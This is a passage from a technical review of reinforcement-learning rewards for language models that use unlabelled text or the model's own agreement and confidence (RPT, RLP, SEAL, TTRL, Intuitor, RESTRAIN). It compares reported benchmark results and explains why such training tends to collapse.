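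In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have the policy read the beginning of a document and reason before predicting what comes next. The prediction may span several tokens. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. Other reward designs they tried, including partial credit for wrong predictions, worked about equally well.

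Most tokens are too easy to predict to be worth reasoning about, so the team ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model on every token in 4,428 competition problems and their solutions, and kept the positions where its predictions were most uncertain. They then used GRPO to train the policy, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for 1,000 steps.

The method takes a great deal of computation per token of text. For each position, the policy generated eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens, so training on one target token could require generating 65,536 tokens. The run used 256 positions per step and covered roughly 256,000 in total, whereas ordinary pre-training learns from every token in a corpus of trillions.

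| Way of predicting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, directly | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Original model, after reasoning | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Trained model, after reasoning | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

These figures are percentages of correct predictions on held-out text from the same collection. Before training, the policy predicted very poorly when it reasoned first, so much of what it learned must have been how to do this unusual task at all. The fair comparison is with direct prediction, which the trained policy beats by three to four percentage points.

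Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9 to 71.1 percent. On 200 questions with checkable answers, the model scored 56.3 percent, compared with 51.2 percent for the original. Further training with answer checks raised these scores to 58.3 and 52.7 percent. Dong and colleagues call the model a stronger foundation for later training, and it is, but almost all of its lead was there before the further training. They also compare it with a copy trained on the same text by ordinary next-token prediction, which fell to 10.7 percent. This drop shows how easily training on plain text can damage a reasoning model, but it also makes the copy a weak baseline.

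*Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward on a few selected tokens and ordinary next-token prediction on the many predictable ones.

### Longer passages and gains in likelihood

A single token is very little to predict after a long piece of reasoning. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, instead have the policy predict the next sentence, or a missing sentence given the text on both sides of it. Predictions of that length rarely match the original word for word, so a generative reward model judges whether the two mean the same thing.

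The first version required the prediction to match exactly one sentence in meaning. Predictions often failed this test because sentences vary so much in content. One may contain a single formula, and the next may solve a whole subproblem. The final version shows the judge several of the following sentences and accepts any prediction that matches the beginning of that passage. Training became more stable, and the policy wrote longer responses and did better on mathematics.

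A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 59.7 to 64.8 percent on MMLU-Pro and from 20.6 to 27.2 percent on AIME 2024. After further training with answer checks, its lead on AIME 2024 over a model that had skipped the text stage shrank from 6.6 points to 2.3. The training data also included selected question-and-answer pairs for mathematics, so the gains can't all be attributed to unlabelled text. The method depends on a learned judge and has the weaknesses of such judges, although Li and colleagues present it as free of human annotation.

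Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, go back to single tokens but reward the gain in likelihood:

r = log p(next token | text, reasoning) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p is the policy and p̄ is a slowly updated copy of it that predicts without reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability of the real next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The copy is updated slowly because a frozen copy would become an outdated comparison, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues expect that a copy with no lag would encourage reward hacking.

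This reward handles uncertainty better than exact matching does. Suppose a sentence is equally likely to continue with "steps" or "examples", and the baseline gives each a probability of 0.5. Reasoning that leaves these probabilities unchanged receives a reward of 0. If the reasoning instead raises the probability of "steps" to 0.99, the reward is 0.68 when the next word is "steps" and −3.91 when it is "examples", for an average of −1.61. Under exact matching, a policy that always guesses "steps" is right half the time and is not penalised for its false confidence.

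Training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 170 million tokens of text took as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion tokens. The resulting model averaged 43.4 percent on mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 38.0 for ordinary training with the same computation and 34.2 for the original model. The method also did better than Dong and colleagues' at equal computation, 42.9 to 35.7. However, Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran that comparison themselves, and they used a base model without the reasoning ability that Dong and colleagues' model had at the start. Web pages worked nearly as well as curated reasoning data.

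For a 12-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.8 to 61.3 percent, but the gap to the ordinary model was only 2.8 points after both had the same fine-tuning and answer-check training. The original model probably already contained the knowledge needed for many of the answers but had too little training in reasoning its way to them, which the later training would have supplied anyway.

### Turning text into checkable questions

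Text can also be turned into multiple-choice questions, whose answers can be checked exactly. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to remove an important passage from a text and write plausible but wrong alternatives. The policy has to pick the original passage from the list, and the trainer only has to compare letters. The team made over 700,000 such tasks from forum proofs, textbook answers and programming solutions without tests.

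Open-ended gap-filling was also tried, but models already trained extensively with reinforcement learning tended to ignore the gap and solve the whole problem from scratch.

The tasks helped models that had stopped improving. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 0.79 points across 15 benchmarks when training continued on the old problems alone, but gained 2.27 points when the new tasks were added. In cybersecurity, where no open training problems with checkable answers existed, 100 training steps on tasks made from web pages raised the average on three benchmarks by 4.44 points.

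Lu and colleagues also report that about 70 percent of the new tasks were effective for a heavily trained model, meaning that the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, compared with 25 percent of the old problems. But with nine options, a policy that guessed at random would succeed at least once in 16 attempts on 85 percent of tasks, and would nearly always fail at least once too, so the benchmark gains are better evidence that the model learns something from the tasks.

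*ARES* (2026) avoids multiple choice by turning documents into questions with reference answers and weighted rubrics, which brings back the need for a judge.

### Rewarding a model for the training data it writes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage and writes its own training material about it, called a self-edit. The trainer fine-tunes a copy of the model on this material, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. The copy's accuracy is the reward for the self-edit.

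GRPO and PPO were unstable here, so the team kept the best of several self-edits for each passage and trained the model to imitate it, much as STaR trains a model on its own correct solutions. The table gives a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy after learning from one passage at a time or from 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
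| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's notes, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Restating a passage clearly helps more than repeating it. After two rounds of training, the small model's notes outperformed GPT-4.1's, by less than a point for single passages and by a larger margin for 200 passages.

In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to vary the examples in visual puzzles and which training settings to use. Its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 percent, or from 8 to 29 successes in 40 attempts. The attempts were spread evenly over eight puzzles, all of which the team had selected as solvable with the right settings.

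SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to compute each reward, because it has to fine-tune and test a model. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits each needs two to three hours of computation. The model also gradually forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones. Every passage needs its own questions and answers, so SEAL can't yet learn from unlabelled text. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too, but it might then favour questions that its self-edits happen to answer.

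*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program for changing the system, including the software around the model. SEAL only chooses training data and settings.

### Wrong, guessable and memorised text

All these rewards measure agreement with text that a person or a model wrote. A policy earns reward for predicting a web page's errors along with the rest of its text. SEAL would reward notes that teach a false passage well if the questions repeated the passage's mistake. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their forum solutions are incomplete. Unlike the scattered wrong answers that Rahman and colleagues tested, popular misconceptions recur across the web in similar words, which makes them learnable.

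Some text is predictable without any reasoning, so Dong and colleagues skip easy tokens, and Lu and colleagues drop web-based tasks that the policy always solves. Neither filter distinguishes difficult inferences from arbitrary word choices. In one published example, Dong and colleagues' model reasons about whether a lesson on vectors will go on to offer "examples", "steps" or "methods", a choice that mathematical insight would not settle.

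Memorised text causes a similar problem, because a policy that has memorised a document can predict it after any reasoning. Subtracting a baseline helps. If the model already gives the next token a probability of 0.98 without reasoning, the reward under RLP can be at most 0.02. Exact matching has no such safeguard. If only some of the rollouts produce the memorised token, training reinforces whatever reasoning happened to come before it.

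None of these rewards checks the reasoning itself. In the pens example, A's sound calculation receives 0.38 and B's nonsensical one receives 0.35. To show that their training produces real deliberation, Dong and colleagues counted words such as "probably" and "alternatively" in the model's reasoning. The counts show a change of style, but nonsensical reasoning like B's could contain those words too.

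## Rewards from the model's own agreement and confidence

Rewards can also come from the policy itself rather than from reference answers or unlabelled text. They can be based on how often its answers agree, how concentrated its token probabilities are, or how it grades its own solutions. Training then requires only a set of questions.

### Majority voting

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the policy's most common answer as the label. For each question, the policy writes a group of solutions and a script extracts the final answers. Solutions that give the most common answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the policy trains on the test questions, without their correct answers.

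In the pens group, 8 wins with a plurality of two votes, since 12 and 24 get one each. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the same as from an answer check, so training reinforces the nonsensical B as much as A. If a weaker policy answers 8, 24, 24 and 24, the vote picks 24, so the only right solution gets an advantage of −1.73 and the three wrong ones get +0.58 each. Training then makes the mistake more common, and the next vote is even more likely to pick 24.

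Zuo and colleagues used 64 solutions per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 48.6 to 63.7 percent on MATH-500. The model needs some initial ability for the method to work, though. A Mistral model that solved 0.8 percent of AIME problems before training solved none afterwards.

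These gains were measured on the training questions, so they aren't comparable with results on questions a model never trained on. But Zuo and colleagues also found that training the Qwen model on one benchmark improved its accuracy on the others.

### Low entropy and self-certainty

Voting only works if a script can extract and compare the answers. Confidence rewards don't need a final answer, because the trainer computes them from the policy's probabilities for the next token. Let pₜ(j) be the probability of token j at position t, T the number of tokens in the solution, and V the size of the vocabulary. The simplest confidence reward is negative entropy:

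r = (1/T) · Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ(j) · log pₜ(j)

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead use self-certainty, which measures how far the probabilities are from uniform:

r = −(1/(T·V)) · Σₜ Σⱼ log(V · pₜ(j))

With a vocabulary of two tokens, the values at a single position are as follows.

| Probabilities | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
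| 0.90 and 0.10 | −0.33 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | −0.06 | 1.61 |

Negative entropy can't rise above zero, while self-certainty keeps growing as unlikely tokens become even less likely. Neither measures correctness, so both rely on the policy being more confident when its answer is correct.

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. The table compares self-certainty with two other rewards, each used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH's 7,500 training problems. The last two columns are programming benchmarks.

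| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer check | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, Intuitor scores two to three points below the answer check, although Zhao and colleagues say the two match. The vote comes closer to the answer check than Intuitor does. Intuitor's advantage in this table is in programming, which it wasn't trained on.

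Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, repeated the comparison and also ran it with a 7-billion-parameter model, with much the same result both times. However, the smaller model's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 36.9 to 24.5 percent with Intuitor, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found almost no change. Wen and colleagues propose a different reward, which favours solutions that would change the policy's parameters least if it trained on them. The larger model averaged 69.8 percent in mathematics with this reward, compared with 67.1 with the answer check and 66.5 with Intuitor. The reward needs a correction for length, without which solutions grew much longer and accuracy collapsed.

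### Self-judging and the two-way split

The policy can also judge its own solution, and the trainer uses the verdict as the reward. Unlike the judges described earlier, the policy is not separately trained on labelled verdicts. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution takes only arithmetic, so it is easier than searching for one.

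Self-judging worked much better than a confidence reward on this task. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy later recovered, and the policy's true accuracy kept rising throughout. The results depended heavily on the starting model. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 percent to over 80 percent with either of two judging prompts, while its base version improved with only one of them.

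These rewards are hard to classify as either model-centric or data-centric. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues call them model-specific in their survey, but nobody trains a reward model to produce them. Majority voting uses the same matching script as a verifiable reward, with the policy's majority answer in place of the stored one. The scorer also changes with every policy update, unlike a frozen reward model or a list of answers, so a policy can increase its reward simply by becoming more uniform or more confident.

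He et al. make a different distinction, between intrinsic rewards, which come from the policy's own state, and external rewards, which come from text or from procedures such as running a program. They count self-judging as external because checking is easier than solving. That classification seems generous, since the policy still produces the verdict. A calculator would be an external checker for Countdown, and its accuracy would not drop at step 200 of training.

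### Gains from random and wrong rewards

When a model improves after training with a reward that uses no labels, the reward may not be the cause. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on MATH-500 and AIME even with rewards that were random, deliberately wrong or based only on format. The same rewards produced little improvement in Llama and OLMo models.

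One suspicion was that Qwen had seen the test problems before (contamination). Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, checked this by giving models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word for 21 percent of them and Llama-3.1-8B for 4 percent. Neither could do this for any problem in Operation, a set of puzzles about unfamiliar mathematical operations.

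They then trained both models with several rewards, on mathematics problems for the MATH-500 results and on logic puzzles from the SynLogic collection for the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Operation | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
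| Correct answers | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |
| Majority vote | 69.4 | 56.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 | 67.2 | 1.5 |
| Low entropy | 70.8 | 67.2 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 0.8 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Wrong answers | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 | 0.8 |
| Format only | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 68.8 | 0.8 |

Random and wrong rewards helped both models on Operation, where there was no sign of contamination, so contamination isn't necessary for the effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether the model can already do the task, which they measure by how often at least one of several attempts is right. On SynLogic, neither model learned much unless it was rewarded for correct answers.

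One set of counterfactual puzzles doesn't fit this pattern. Wu and colleagues count it among the tasks that both models could already do, but voting slightly lowered both scores. The Operation result also doesn't rule out that contamination partly explains the MATH-500 results. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that misleading rewards push Qwen towards retrieving memorised answers.

Format probably accounts for part of the gain too. Rewarding Qwen only for its format raised its MATH-500 score by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 points from random rewards. A random reward favours no kind of solution on average, so any systematic change must come from another part of the training procedure. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to the clipping of large updates. Under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change the policy's entropy.

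The result for OLMo also depends on the checkpoint from which training starts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 with random rewards on synthetic grade-school problems. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Some runs with random rewards reached high accuracy when they started from checkpoints in the later, more specialised phase of pre-training.

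A label-free method therefore has to beat a random reward, preferably on more than one model family, before its gains are good evidence that the signal works. In the table, voting and low entropy beat random rewards on MATH-500 with both models. On Operation, voting does only slightly better than random rewards with Qwen and slightly worse with Llama.

### Why training rises and then collapses

These rewards are more likely to fail in longer training. Rahman and colleagues trained models on 1,024 problems without providing any answers. Self-certainty led to collapse with every model and subject they tried. Voting worked only for Qwen models specialised in mathematics. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions for a while, but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, so its samples always agreed.

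Training with voting failed on their Llama models, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for Llama. Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions, which may explain the difference. The preparation that helped a Llama base model tolerate corrupted answers also let it learn from votes. Fine-tuning on written reasoning was the essential part of that preparation, and the extra mathematical text strengthened its effect.

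He and colleagues explain the collapse as sharpening, in which training makes the policy's existing preferences stronger. Suppose the commonest answer has probability p. If the trainer fully optimised the voting reward against a KL penalty of strength β, the new probability would be

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and a starting probability of 0.5, three such rounds raise the probability to 0.73, 0.88 and then 0.95. The arithmetic is the same whether the answer is 8 or 24. Actual updates make only part of this change, but He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1 as long as the most common answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. The solutions that reach this answer keep their relative probabilities, so the ratio of B's probability to A's would stay the same as at the start.

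They tested five such rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with about 17,000 problems. At first, voting matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The rewards failed in different ways:

- **Probability of the whole solution:** solutions became very short, because every extra token lowers the product.
- **Low entropy:** solutions filled with repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.
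- **Voting and self-certainty:** accuracy declined more gradually.

Tuning the training settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps at best. Small training sets were an exception to the collapse that He and colleagues call inevitable. Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more did not. Training on 32 problems improved scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 even when the problems were chosen because nearly all the votes were wrong. Training on the 40 AMC problems themselves was also stable, which fits TTRL's success on small test sets.

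He et al. attribute the stability to smaller changes in the policy. GRPO may also contribute, because a group whose solutions all agree produces no update. A small set of problems therefore soon stops producing updates, while a large set continues to produce them from groups whose solutions still disagree.

Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse when trained with voting rewards also gained more from training on correct answers. A developer could use the time to collapse to choose a starting model without any labels, while generating less than a fifth of the tokens needed for full training runs on correct answers.

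### How wrong votes can give useful updates

Sharpening alone doesn't explain all the gains. If training only strengthened the most common answer to each problem, accuracy could never exceed that of the initial majority vote. In the TTRL experiments, the Qwen model's majority vote was right on 66.4 percent of MATH-500 before training, and its average single attempt exceeded that figure afterwards. He and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. After they trained on single problems where the most confident solution was mostly wrong, the model's answers to two unrelated problems went from wrong to right.

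*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why a single wrong vote does little harm. Each update sums the gradients from many problems and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the policy's output on that problem. Wrong votes do matter if many of their gradients point in the same direction.

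Suppose each of 256 problems contributes a push of 0.2 in a shared useful direction and an error of size 1 in an unrelated direction. The useful pushes add up to about 51. The errors partly cancel, so they add up to only about 16, because the sum of unrelated errors grows with the square root of their number. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 256, far more than the useful part.

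Wilson and colleagues measured these directions for five Qwen and Llama models. After they corrected for sampling noise, updates from votes pointed in the same direction as updates from correct answers, within the margin of error. In the first batch for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update from votes still raised the expected true reward on 82 percent of them.

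They also flipped 20 percent of the correct labels. Doing this at random left the direction unchanged, but choosing which labels to flip by solution length lowered the cosine between the two directions to 0.29, where 1 means they coincide. When they flipped 31 percent this way, the cosine became negative, so the update pointed away from the correct one. The original Intuitor reward scored 0.90 on a small Qwen model because it favours confident text on every problem. A version corrected for length scored only 0.76 to 0.79 on the Llama models. These results are consistent with voting outlasting most other label-free rewards, but not with the slow decline He and colleagues saw for self-certainty.

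The result applies to single updates, and the training runs show its limits. After 20 steps on the Qwen3 model, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes as the reward and by 26.2 points with correct answers. But majority-vote accuracy over 64 solutions rose from 74.7 percent to only 77.2 percent with votes, compared with 84.5 percent with correct answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that, over the nine steps they tracked, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They expect voting to fail where the same misconception affects many problems, or where training keeps repeating the same problems.

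The second prediction is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' stable runs on 32 problems, which the policy saw at every step. Those runs may have stayed stable because they stopped producing updates early, but neither group tested this. There is also no agreed way to tell beforehand which individual votes are trustworthy, which *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies as an obstacle to designing better methods.

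### Penalising weak agreement

Most remedies treat a narrow win in the vote as a warning. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, found that a correct answer often appears among 64 attempts even when the vote goes to another one. Their method makes three changes to voting:

1. Each distinct answer serves as a possible label, with more weight on the more frequent ones.
2. If the commonest answer has fewer than three of the 16 votes, every solution in the group gets a negative advantage.
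3. Problems on which the untrained model's answers disagreed get less weight throughout training.

The second change treats every solution as wrong, including any correct ones. It pushes the policy away from all its current attempts in the hope that it will find a better one. Without it, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 42.1 percent instead of 51.0, and ignoring the uncertain problems worked no better. Doubling the penalty lowered accuracy on every benchmark. Removing the first change caused training to collapse.

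| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Four mathematics benchmarks | All six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 38.0 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 40.0 | 42.2 |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1 | 51.0 |
| Correct answers | 49.0 | 51.4 |

Yu and colleagues report that their method, RESTRAIN, nearly matches training on correct answers. This holds for the overall average, which includes two science benchmarks where RESTRAIN did better. In mathematics, the subject of the training problems, it was three points behind. On a second model, an 8-billion-parameter one derived from Llama, it was almost four points behind overall. Their most striking figure, a 140.7 percent improvement over TTRL on AIME 2025, comes from this second model, on which TTRL scored 2.7 percent and RESTRAIN scored 6.5 percent.

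Training with plain voting collapsed after 50 steps on a set of 14,000 problems, while RESTRAIN remained stable throughout its run. RESTRAIN still takes all its information from the policy, so none of its filters removes a wrong answer that the policy gives confidently.

Other methods vary the same idea. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong and adds negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) turns self-certainty into a yes-or-no reward by comparing solutions, instead of maximising average self-certainty. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses external tools to check candidate answers. These checks can overturn a confident mistake, but only where a suitable tool exists.

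### Scores from another model family

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, take the confidence signal from a different model. A frozen model, usually from another family, reads the policy's response, and each token's reward is the log-probability that this model assigns to it:

rₜ = log π_V(yₜ | x, y_{<t})

where π_V is the other model, which they call the verifier. It has no special training as a judge and sees no reference answer. Because its parameters don't change, the policy can't raise the reward just by becoming surer of itself. This puts the method back among the model-centric signals.

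The on-policy distillation reward uses the same formula but also subtracts the policy's own log-probability. Without that term, a policy gets a higher reward by always writing the text most predictable to the verifier than by matching the verifier's probabilities, and only the KL penalty discourages this. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the policy could collapse in this way. They didn't observe a collapse, but they also didn't train for long.

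They tested policies with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended instructions, where voting has no answers to count. Two language models judged the results. Trained policies won 52.5 to 71.4 percent of comparisons with their own starting models, counting a tie as half a win. For the smallest Qwen policy, the choice of verifier made a clear difference:

| Verifier | Wins against the starting model, % |
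|---|---|
| Random parameters | 55.8 |
| A copy of the starting model | 63.0 |
| Best model from another family | 70.0 |

Even a verifier with random parameters produced a small gain, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on the verifier's knowledge. The rest seems to, and stronger verifiers generally worked better. Gorbett and Shirazi also say their method matches DPO without using preference labels, but their policy won only 44 percent of comparisons with the DPO model. They didn't test it on mathematics. A high probability from another model is weak evidence that a calculation is right, because two models trained on similar text can both assign high probability to the same wrong step.
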